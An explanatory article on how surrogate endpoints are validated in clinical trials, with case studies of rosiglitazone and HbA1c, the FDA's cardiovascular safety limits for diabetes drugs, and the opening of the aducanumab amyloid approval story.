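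Random assignment does not solve the problem either. It makes the treatment groups comparable, but patients with high and low surrogate values may still differ in other ways, such as how badly the heart is scarred. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, add that no number of trials could verify most of the criteria statisticians have proposed for surrogates. Some criteria concern how a treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are related in each patient, but researchers can observe a patient only with the treatment or only without it.

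Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention improved blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. A 2024 reporting checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

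### Comparing effects across trials

Daniels and Hughes proposed a more practical test. They asked whether the trials in which a treatment had a larger effect on the surrogate were also the trials in which it had a larger effect on the outcome. Their model is a straight line through the results of many trials:

θᵢ = α + βγᵢ + eᵢ

Here γᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and θᵢ is its effect on the outcome. The slope β shows how much the outcome effect changes with the surrogate effect. (This β is not the one in the proportion explained.) The error eᵢ has variance τ², which measures how far the trials scatter around the line. For a good surrogate, β is clearly different from zero and τ² is small. The intercept α should be close to zero, because otherwise treatments tend to affect the outcome even when they leave the surrogate unchanged.

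They applied the model to HIV trials, with the change in CD4 count over six months as the surrogate and AIDS or death within two years as the outcome. The table groups 21 of their comparisons, all involving drugs in the same class as AZT. Each compares a test drug or dose with a standard treatment or placebo.

| CD4 change on the test treatment, relative to the comparison group | Comparisons | Comparisons with a lower rate of AIDS or death on the test treatment |
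|---|---|---|
| Better by more than 25 cells | 10 | 10 |
| Better by up to 25 cells | 6 | 3 |
| Worse | 5 | 1 |

Large differences in CD4 count predicted the direction of the difference in AIDS or death every time, while small improvements predicted it no better than chance. This pattern is less conclusive than it looks because many of the differences in these outcomes were small enough to be due to chance, some comparisons share a control group, and six of the ten comparisons in the top row were against placebo. A regulator choosing between two active drugs with similar CD4 results would have learned little from the surrogate.

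Buyse and colleagues developed the approach into two measures, each between 0 and 1. The first concerns individual-level surrogacy:

R²(individual) = σₛₜ² ÷ (σₛₛ σₜₜ)

This is the squared correlation between patients' surrogate values and their outcomes, after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. The second concerns trial-level surrogacy, and in its simplest form it is

R²(trial) = d_ab² ÷ (d_aa d_bb)

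where d_aa is the variance across trials of the treatment's effect on the surrogate, d_bb is the variance of its effect on the outcome, and d_ab is their covariance. An R²(trial) of 1 means that anyone who knew the effect on the surrogate could predict the effect on the outcome exactly. An R²(trial) of 0 means that knowing it would not help.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on ovarian cancer and on age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision.

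| | Ovarian cancer | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Time until the cancer progresses | Change in vision at 6 months |
| Outcome | Survival | Change in vision at 12 months |
| R²(individual) | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| R²(trial) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Time to progression was accepted as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer, but vision at six months was rejected as a surrogate for vision at a year. The rejected surrogate was the same eye test given six months earlier, so common sense is not a reliable way to choose surrogates.

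The ovarian result has limits. The analysis included only four trials, so it mostly compared treatment centres within the two larger ones. All four trials tested the same change, adding one drug to a combination of two others. The surrogate would not have saved much time either, because most patients died within a year of progression.

Cancer researchers often treat a surrogate as strong if its R²(trial) is at least 0.85. Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem (2026), in *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, report that only an estimated 23 percent of cancer surrogates reach this level for overall survival. The choice of 0.85 has no theoretical basis, and Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, argue that the right cut-off depends on the context.

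### Why one kind of surrogacy can hold without the other

Suppose three drugs each suppress extra beats in 80 percent of patients, compared with 20 percent on placebo. The first has no other effect, the second adds 2 percentage points to every patient's yearly risk of death, and the third adds 5. With the death rates from the earlier example, 3.6 percent of patients die each year on the first drug, 5.6 percent on the second and 8.6 percent on the third, compared with 5.4 percent on placebo. In every group, patients with suppressed beats die less often than the rest, so the surrogate predicts death at the individual level. But the surrogate results are identical in all three trials, so they can't be used to tell the good drug from the slightly harmful one or the very harmful one.

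A noisy measure can predict outcomes poorly for individual patients but well for large groups. A single blood-pressure reading varies with the time of day and how nervous the patient is, so it may be a weak predictor of whether that patient will have a stroke. In a trial with thousands of patients, most of this noise averages out, and the average difference in blood pressure between the groups could predict the difference in strokes well.

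A regulator deciding whether a drug works needs trial-level surrogacy, because the decision depends on the drug's average effect. Buyse and colleagues also want individual-level surrogacy. They regard a strong link within individuals as a sign that the surrogate and the outcome are causally connected, and they doubt that a surrogate without that link will be reliable. This precaution is reasonable when there are only a few trials, because treatment effects on the surrogate and the outcome can then correlate by chance.

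Trial-level surrogacy takes much more data to establish. One trial with a few hundred patients can show that a surrogate and an outcome are associated in individuals, but the trial-level measure needs many randomised trials that followed patients long enough to observe the outcome. With too little data, the calculation itself can fail. When Buyse and colleagues simulated sets of ten small trials with little variation between them, their software found a solution in only 44 percent of attempts.

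### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough?

Doctors cannot use an R² of 0.7 or 0.9 to interpret a particular result. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure that is easier to use. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a nonzero effect on the outcome.

Suppose that in past trials of blood-pressure drugs, each point of reduction prevented 3 percent of strokes, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. If a new drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, the best guess is 12 percent fewer strokes, but the true result could be anywhere from 27 percent fewer to 3 percent more. The range excludes zero only when the reduction exceeds 5 points, so 5 points is the threshold for predicting that a drug prevents strokes. If past trials had agreed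 more closely and the margin were 6 percentage points, the threshold would be 2 points.

A company cannot overcome a high threshold by running a bigger trial of the surrogate. More patients would make the estimated effect on blood pressure more precise, but part of the margin comes from the scatter between past trials, and only more trials that count strokes can show whether that scatter is smaller than estimated. If no realistic drug could reach the threshold, the surrogate is useless for approval, even if its R² is fairly high. Passing the threshold suggests only that the drug has some benefit, which may be too small to justify its side effects.

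### Why validation applies only to a particular use

Prentice made the treatment part of his definition, so a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. He expected that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for coronary heart disease in trials of blood-pressure drugs, but not in trials of drugs that lower cholesterol. A cholesterol drug could prevent heart attacks without changing blood pressure.

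A surrogate can also work for one drug and fail for another that changes it in the same direction. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial in the 1970s, neither clofibrate nor niacin reduced total deaths, although both lower cholesterol. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. The results may differ because the drugs lowered cholesterol by different amounts or because of their other effects, and no one could have told which from cholesterol readings alone.

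The disease matters as well. Time to progression did well as a surrogate in ovarian cancer, but a similar measure, progression-free survival, did not pass as one in advanced stomach cancer. An analysis of 4,069 patients in 20 randomised trials found only a moderate correlation between treatments' effects on progression-free survival and their effects on overall survival, as Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) recall in a conference abstract. The outcome matters too. For example, the FDA does not accept HbA1c as a surrogate for heart attacks.

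Researchers have to judge whether a surrogate validated for one intervention also applies to others. Prentice thought that a surrogate validated for one mammography programme might work for similar programmes. Fleming and DeMets were stricter about blood pressure, accepting it as a surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which had prevented strokes and deaths in trials, but not for calcium channel blockers, a newer class that had only been shown to lower blood pressure. Their caution was sensible, but one calcium channel blocker, amlodipine, later did about as well as a diuretic at preventing heart attacks in ALLHAT, a US trial with more than 33,000 patients that reported in 2002. However, more patients on amlodipine developed heart failure.

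A new type of drug is the hardest case, because no earlier trial has tested the surrogate on it. Accelerated approval often requires assuming that the surrogate will still predict the outcome, which Buyse and colleagues call a "leap of faith." They say the justification has to come mainly from biology, with statistics in support.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

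The extra heartbeats show how this can happen in medicine. Suppose the beats do no harm and are only a sign of scarring. The 20 percent of patients without frequent beats have little scarring and die at a rate of 3 percent a year, while the other 80 percent die at a rate of 6 percent. A drug removes the beats in three-quarters of the scarred patients and does nothing else. The overall death rate stays at 5.4 percent. But the group without frequent beats now includes 60 scarred patients for every 20 with little scarring, so its death rate rises from 3 percent to 5.25 percent. Doctors could once identify low-risk patients by the absence of frequent beats, but the treatment has destroyed most of that information.

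The same problem affects a newer kind of surrogate, the predictions of AI models. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider a model that learns to predict heart failure from heart tracings of untreated patients. If the model predicts a lower risk after treatment, the treatment may have helped, or it may have changed the tracing without changing the disease. Researchers can't tell which from the model's accuracy in untreated patients or from treated patients' tracings alone. They also need to know what happened to some of the treated patients. Dean and colleagues are more confident about AI that automates an existing measurement, such as reading a liver biopsy, because the model then only has to agree with the pathologist, although this doesn't show whether the biopsy predicts the patient's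 health.

A treatment can also interfere with the measurement. Doctors often use the blood level of a protein called PSA to decide which men to biopsy for prostate cancer. Fleming and DeMets worried that finasteride, a drug then in a cancer prevention trial, would change PSA levels and therefore which men had biopsies. A difference in the number of cancers found might then partly reflect who had been biopsied.

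Selection makes these problems worse. A company that tests a hundred compounds and develops the few with the largest effect on a surrogate will pick some that did well in a small trial only by chance. It may also favour compounds that affect the surrogate strongly through a harmful mechanism. This can happen without any cheating, and the same applies to an AI developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score.

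A measure can still predict the outcome after people start targeting it. Doctors have been trying to lower their patients' blood pressure for decades, and doing so still prevents strokes, because high pressure itself damages blood vessels. But a new drug could lower blood pressure and also cause a harm that experience with older drugs would not reveal.

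## Did rosiglitazone's effect on blood sugar hide harm to the heart?

Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar, a surrogate with much better evidence behind it than the extra heartbeats used as one in the 1980s. The drug also caused heart failure, which a blood sugar test cannot detect. Whether it also caused heart attacks is still unsettled, even though researchers have pooled more than 130 randomised trials.

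### What HbA1c predicts

Sugar in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached. Red cells live for about three months, so the figure reflects average blood sugar over that time. HbA1c is below 5.7 percent in most healthy people, and doctors often aim for about 7 percent in patients with diabetes.

There is strong evidence that lowering HbA1c protects small blood vessels. According to the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document for drug companies, a large trial showed conclusively that tight control of blood sugar reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves in type 1 diabetes. The agency called the evidence for type 2 diabetes, the more common form, "compelling".

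Heart attacks and most strokes start in larger arteries, where the evidence that lowering blood sugar helps is much weaker. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) calls the effect of lower blood sugar on these arteries "unpredictable". This is a serious gap in blood sugar as a surrogate, because cardiovascular disease causes more than 65 percent of deaths in people with diabetes.

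### How the drug reached the market

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, on 25 May 1999 to improve blood sugar control. It was the second drug of its class in the United States. The first, troglitazone, sometimes caused liver failure. Misbin (1999), the FDA medical officer who assessed rosiglitazone, wrote that the agency gave the drug a priority review because it looked less likely than troglitazone to cause hepatitis.

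The trials behind the approval already showed two signs of possible harm to the heart, according to the cardiologist Steven Nissen's *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris* (2013). Rosiglitazone raised LDL cholesterol by an average of 18.6 percent. Patients on it also had 1.8 times the rate of events caused by poor blood supply to the heart, although the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 3.6, so the difference could have been due to chance. The FDA based its approval on the drug's improvement of blood sugar, a validated surrogate, even though it worsened LDL cholesterol, which was also a validated surrogate.

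European regulators saw similar data and were more cautious. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) refused in 1999 to allow rosiglitazone as a first treatment, mainly because of doubts about its effects on the heart. In 2000 the EMA accepted the drug as an addition to other treatments, but not for patients with heart failure or in combination with insulin. It also asked the manufacturer, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), to run a cardiovascular safety trial.

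The FDA came close to demanding outcome data for one use of the drug. In 2001 it refused to approve rosiglitazone in combination with insulin, because small improvements in the surrogate did not justify the added risk of heart failure. Its reviewers wanted longer trials that showed less illness and fewer deaths. Nobody ran those trials, but the FDA approved the combination in 2003, then advised doctors against using it in 2007.

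### The 2007 meta-analysis

Nissen and Wolski, both at the Cleveland Clinic, could study the question only because GSK had to post its trial results online. They looked for randomised trials that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a comparison group that did not take rosiglitazone. Of the 116 trials they screened, 48 qualified, and 42 of those had recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death.

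| | Rosiglitazone | Comparison group | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,560 | 12,283 | |
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |

When events are this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks, so 1.43 means about a 43 percent higher risk of heart attack. Yet in the raw totals, heart attacks were slightly less common on rosiglitazone (0.55 percent of patients) than in the comparison groups (0.59 percent). These totals are distorted because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. One of the longest, ADOPT, had 1,456 patients on rosiglitazone and 2,895 on other drugs, so it added many heart attacks to the comparison total. Nissen and Wolski avoided this distortion by comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results.

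Nissen and Wolski's data had weaknesses that statistical analysis could not fix. The trials were not designed to study the heart, and most had no independent committee to check reported heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski had only summary counts, without the dates of events or definitions of a heart attack. They acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the result.

The choice of statistical method mattered too. The meta-analysis had to leave out trials with no events, and Friedrich and colleagues (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that results from such sparse data can vary substantially with the method. Unequal drop-out may also have biased the comparison. In two-thirds of a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, described in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, a higher share of comparison patients than of rosiglitazone patients dropped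 out. Investigators have less time to record heart attacks in patients who leave early, so this pattern would make rosiglitazone look worse.

Meta-analyses by GSK and the FDA gave similar results. But they drew on many of the same trials, so their agreement is only weak evidence that those trials counted heart attacks reliably.

### RECORD and the dispute over it

RECORD, the trial that the EMA had requested, enrolled 4,447 patients who were already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, two standard diabetes treatments. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. After an average of 5.5 years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group had been hospitalized or had died because of cardiovascular disease. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the hazard ratio, which compares the two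 groups' rates of these events over time, was 0.99, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.16. The investigators had planned to conclude that rosiglitazone was no worse if the upper end of that interval was below 1.20.

That total hid a difference in heart failure, which hospitalized or killed 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 in the other group. This was about one extra case for every 69 patients treated with rosiglitazone.

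For heart attacks the result was inconclusive. The hazard ratio was 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63, and this includes the 43 percent increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. RECORD was simply too small to test their estimate. The number of heart attacks needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting an increase of that size is roughly

4 × 10.5 ÷ (ln 1.43)² ≈ 330

and RECORD had 120.

Critics also distrusted the way RECORD collected its data. Patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The committee that judged the events did not know, but it could judge only the events that local doctors reported. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, reviewed 549 patients' case report forms and told a 2010 advisory meeting that nobody could depend on the trial for evidence about safety, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions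 suggested*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, agreed that "we can't rely on those results", the medical news site MDedge reported.

The FDA then required GSK to pay for an independent review. A team at Duke University searched the trial's records for every possible heart attack, stroke and death and reassessed each one without knowing which treatment the patient had received. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reported heart attacks in 68 patients on rosiglitazone and 60 in the comparison group. The hazard ratio for heart attack was 1.13, compared with 1.14 in the original analysis.

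This is good evidence that the original committee had not mishandled the events it saw, but weaker evidence that the trial had caught every event. Duke added only 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of nearly 26,000, and its doctors considered the information insufficient for 35 percent of the events they reviewed. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged that they could not correct other biases from the open design. At an FDA meeting in June 2013, one agency reviewer called the Duke work "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive", while Marciniak still rejected it (MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*).

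### What the regulators did

The FDA had been divided since 2007. Its safety office wanted rosiglitazone off the market because it thought the possible risk to so many patients outweighed the uncertainty in the evidence. The office that approves new drugs thought the evidence was too weak to justify withdrawal. Woodcock kept the drug on sale, and in November 2007 the FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the label.

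In July 2010, 12 of the FDA's 33 outside advisers voted for withdrawal, ten for tighter control over prescribing and seven for stronger warnings, according to Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM*. On 23 September, the European Medicines Agency (2010) recommended suspending sales because the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The same day, the FDA announced that it would limit the drug to patients who were already doing well on it, and to those whose blood sugar no other drug could control and who did not want pioglitazone, a drug of the same class. BioWorld's *Avandia gets positive vote but it may be too late to help* reports that the number of US patients on rosiglitazone fell from 2.5 million in 2008 to 4,600 in 2012.

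After the Duke review, the FDA announced in November 2013 that it would remove the restrictions on prescribing. It said that RECORD did "not confirm the signal" of more heart attacks (quoted in HCPLive's *FDA Reduces Restrictions on Diabetes Medication Rosiglitazone*). The FDA (2015) ended the last special controls two years later, but by then doctors had other drugs to prescribe.

### Did the drug cause heart attacks?

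Nissen and other critics hold that rosiglitazone damaged hearts and that regulators should have acted on the early warnings. They argue that the pooled trials consistently pointed towards harm, and that the drug raises LDL cholesterol and makes the body retain fluid, both of which could strain the heart. Defenders reply that the harm was never established, because the signal came from small trials that counted heart attacks poorly and the one large trial did not confirm it. They can also cite an analysis of another trial, BARI 2D, whose patients had diabetes and coronary artery disease. According to MDedge, patients on rosiglitazone had 28 percent fewer deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined than patients not taking drugs of its class. But these patients were not randomly assigned to rosiglitazone, so those who took it may have been healthier in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

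The best later evidence is *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which used the records of individual patients in 33 trials. In 26 of the 29 trials that could be checked against GSK's summaries, the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries did. The table shows how the estimates changed as data accumulated. Figures above 1 mean more harm on rosiglitazone.

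| Data | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
| The same, with interim RECORD results | 1.35 (1.04–1.75) | 1.08 (0.78–1.51) |
| RECORD, Duke review | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) | 0.90 (0.68–1.21) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 33 trials with patient records | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) |
| The same, with 103 more trials | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) | 1.12 (0.72–1.74) |

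On these figures, an increase in heart attacks of 10 or 20 percent is plausible but unproven, and the original 43 percent was probably too high. There is no good evidence of more cardiovascular deaths, though the intervals are too wide to rule them out. Wallach and colleagues did find 54 percent more heart failure among patients taking rosiglitazone, with an interval from 14 to 109 percent. This agrees with RECORD and with what regulators had suspected since 2000. So the drug did harm some patients' hearts by causing heart failure, but its critics and defenders argued mostly about heart attacks.

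GSK had started a double-blind trial, TIDE, that could have settled whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. It was designed to compare the drug with placebo and pioglitazone in 16,000 patients. The FDA halted the trial on ethical grounds in 2010, after about 1,100 patients had joined, although its advisers had voted 19 to 11 to continue it.

### Was the problem the drug or the lower blood sugar?

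Lowering blood sugar might itself harm the heart, for instance by causing dangerously low levels. If so, any diabetes drug that lowered it enough would do the same harm. Investigators in the ACCORD trial tested this by assigning 10,251 patients with long-standing type 2 diabetes to aim for an HbA1c either below 6 percent or between 7 and 7.9 percent, according to Wiki Journal Club's summary. In 2008 they ended treatment to the lower target early because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other.

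Many ACCORD patients took rosiglitazone, more of them in the intensive group, so the drug could have contributed to that group's extra deaths. According to a review on MDedge, neither a particular drug nor low blood sugar shortly before death clearly explained them. ADVANCE, another large trial of tight blood sugar control, found no increase in deaths and no cardiovascular benefit. After about nine years, the ACCORD groups no longer differed clearly in deaths from all causes, according to *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Cardiovascular deaths were still 20 percent more common in the intensive group, down from 49 percent during the treatment period.

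ACCORD found that pushing HbA1c much lower did not protect the hearts of high-risk patients over several years, and may have killed some of them. It cannot isolate rosiglitazone's effect, because doctors chose which drugs to prescribe. RECORD comes closer, because doctors in both groups were trying to control blood sugar and only the drugs differed. The doubled rate of heart failure in its rosiglitazone group is hard to attribute to lower blood sugar.

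Evidence on pioglitazone also suggests that two drugs can both lower blood sugar but affect the heart differently. Pioglitazone is in the same class as rosiglitazone, but in the placebo-controlled PROactive trial it reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths combined by 16 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reduction was a secondary result and the trial's main measure showed no clear benefit.

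### The 1.8 and 1.3 limits

In December 2008 the FDA asked companies to show that new drugs for type 2 diabetes did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. It kept HbA1c as the measure of whether a drug worked and added a separate safety check. Companies had to include older and sicker patients in their trials and have an independent committee judge all cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. They then had to calculate the ratio of risk on the new drug to risk in the comparison group, with a 95 percent confidence interval. The FDA based its next step on the upper end of that interval.

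| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data, usually from a large safety trial, before it applies |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company must run a trial afterwards to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

With two groups of equal size, the upper end is roughly

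risk ratio × e^(3.92 ÷ √D)

where D is the total number of patients who have an event. If the observed ratio is exactly 1, a company needs 45 events to get below 1.8 and 224 to get below 1.3. But even a harmless drug will sometimes come out at 1.1 or 1.2 by bad luck. For a 90 percent chance of passing, the company should plan for about 122 events before approval and 611 in all. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, 611 events means following about 10,000 people for three years. The two limits thus let a company sell its drug after collecting a fifth of the events needed for the final answer.

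The FDA warned that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. With 611 events, that interval would run from 1.28 to 1.76, which is strong evidence of harm.

Rosiglitazone could have failed or passed, depending on the analysis. In the 2007 meta-analysis, the upper end of the confidence interval for heart attacks was 1.98, above both limits. In the Duke review of RECORD, the upper end for cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined was 1.17, below both. The FDA did not name heart failure, the drug's best-established harm, among the events companies had to count.

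### What the outcome trials found

By 2020 companies had completed many of these trials, and none had shown an increase in heart attacks or other events caused by blocked arteries, according to the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). But in one of them, the 2013 SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial of saxagliptin, 3.5 percent of patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent on placebo.

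Some of the drugs protected the heart. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, a 2015 trial of empagliflozin (Jardiance), 3.7 percent of patients on the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9 percent on placebo. Empagliflozin lowers HbA1c only modestly, and ACCORD had found no such benefit from a much larger reduction, so lower blood sugar is unlikely to explain the result. Patients on empagliflozin also had less heart failure. AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* describes how that finding led companies to test this class of drugs as treatments for heart failure. The FDA has since approved empagliflozin and liraglutide (Victoza) to reduce cardiovascular deaths in patients with type 2 diabetes. A company that measured only HbA1c would have missed these benefits.

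The clean record on heart attacks does not prove that HbA1c is a safe guide, because companies drop many dangerous drugs before testing them in a large outcome trial. Muraglitazar, a relative of rosiglitazone, increased heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in ordinary pre-approval trials, and its manufacturer abandoned it.

The results did weaken the case for demanding a huge trial of every new drug. In October 2018 the FDA's advisers split almost evenly over whether to keep the requirement. The Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts* called this the critical question for the agency. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a draft that dropped the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. The draft recommended that late-stage trials provide at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug and include 600 patients with cardiovascular disease and 500 with chronic kidney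 disease. An independent committee would still judge cardiovascular events, but the FDA would ask for a large trial after approval only if the earlier data raised concern.

A database of that size can reveal a large risk but not a moderate one. If the comparison group is as big as the group on the drug and 1 percent of patients have a cardiovascular event each year, the trials would record about 80 events. For a harmless drug, the confidence interval for the relative risk would typically run from about 0.65 to 1.55. If a drug raised the risk by 43 percent, as Nissen and Wolski estimated for rosiglitazone and heart attacks, the trials could easily fail to show a clear increase.

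Benefits can also take years to confirm. The FDA approved semaglutide tablets (Rybelsus) in 2019 because they lowered blood sugar. According to NEJM Clinician, it did not approve them for preventing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in high-risk patients until October 2025, after a placebo-controlled trial with nearly 10,000 people.

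## Was removing amyloid a sound basis for approving aducanumab?

When the FDA approved the heart-rhythm drugs and rosiglitazone, nobody had run a large trial of whether they helped patients. For aducanumab, a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease, the FDA already had two such trials, one showing a small benefit and the other showing none. In June 2021 the agency instead approved the drug based on a surrogate, the reduction in amyloid plaque visible on brain scans.

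### The amyloid hypothesis

Amyloid beta is a protein fragment that clumps into plaques between brain cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the brain makes the fragment faster than it clears it, and the resulting plaques drive changes in a second protein, tau. Tau then forms tangles inside the cells, and the cells die. If this is right, removing amyloid should slow Alzheimer's disease.

The best evidence for using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint is genetic. Some families carry mutations in genes involved in making amyloid, and the carriers accumulate plaque and develop Alzheimer's. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) make this case in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, a paper funded by Biogen, which developed aducanumab. But they also note that plaque builds up over decades and levels off years before symptoms appear, while cognitive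 decline is associated with tau tangles. A drug that removes plaque may therefore come too late for someone who is already forgetful.

Doctors measure plaque with a PET scan, using a radioactive tracer that sticks to the plaque. They often report the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without amyloid and 100 is the average for patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. An older unit, the SUVR, is the ratio of the tracer signal in the areas of interest to the signal in a reference area.

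Before aducanumab, companies had tested many drugs that act on amyloid, and none had slowed the disease. Semagacestat and verubecestat blocked enzymes that produce amyloid, and patients on semagacestat declined faster than those on placebo. The antibodies bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab, which bind to amyloid, did no better than placebo. The Institute for Progress concludes from large trials before aducanumab that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow decline. But most of these drugs cleared very little plaque, so they could have failed either because the amyloid hypothesis was wrong or because they were too weak.

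Aducanumab, an antibody that patients receive by monthly infusion, was much stronger. In an early study of 197 people, higher doses removed more plaque, and patients on the highest dose declined less than those on placebo.

### Two trials with different answers

In 2015 Biogen began two nearly identical trials of aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 1,638 and 1,647 participants. All had amyloid plaque on a brain scan and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Biogen randomly assigned them to a low dose, a high dose or placebo for 18 months.

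The main outcome was a score called the CDR-SB. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18, and a rising score means the patient is getting worse.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021) explains that this analysis pooled the two trials. Biogen later analysed them separately, with more data, and found that one of them, EMERGE, had met its goal. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* describes the announcement of this result as a surprising reversal. The table gives the results for the high dose, with plaque removal measured against placebo.

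| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque removed (SUVR) | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Worsening on placebo (CDR-SB points) | 1.74 | 1.56 |
| Worsening on aducanumab | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Difference (95% interval) | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |

Patients in EMERGE worsened 22 percent less on the high dose than on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo, as *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* also notes. A simple weighted average of the two differences is −0.18 points, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.03, so together the trials do not show a clear benefit. If the drug had the same effect in both trials, chance would produce a gap this wide between their results about one time in twenty.

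Biogen's explanation was that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose. Carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of both Alzheimer's and side effects from these antibodies, were at first limited to a lower dose. Biogen lifted the limit partway through, when ENGAGE had enrolled more of its patients than EMERGE had. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 29 percent of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22 percent in ENGAGE. Chen and colleagues add that the high-dose group in ENGAGE happened to include a few patients who declined extremely fast. Both explanations are plausible, but Biogen found them only after seeing the results. A gap of seven percentage points also seems too small to explain the loss of the whole benefit, and it cannot explain why ENGAGE patients on the low dose did better than those on the high dose.

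The side effects were much clearer. Scans showed brain swelling or bleeding in 41 percent of patients on the high dose and 10 percent on placebo. About three-quarters of those affected had no symptoms, and the FDA counted 0.3 percent as serious. *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer’s Disease* puts swelling alone at about 35 percent of high-dose patients. In EMERGE, swelling affected 43 percent of APOE4 carriers and 18 percent of non-carriers. Across both trials, 19 percent of high-dose patients had tiny bleeds, and 0.3 percent had a bleed larger than a cubic centimetre. Swelling could also bias the main outcome, because patients who have it may guess that they are on the drug, and the CDR-SB depends on what patients and relatives tell the interviewer.

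### How the FDA came to rely on amyloid

In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce reconstructed the decision from more than 500,000 pages of documents. In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the stopped trials together. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, many of which nobody recorded properly.

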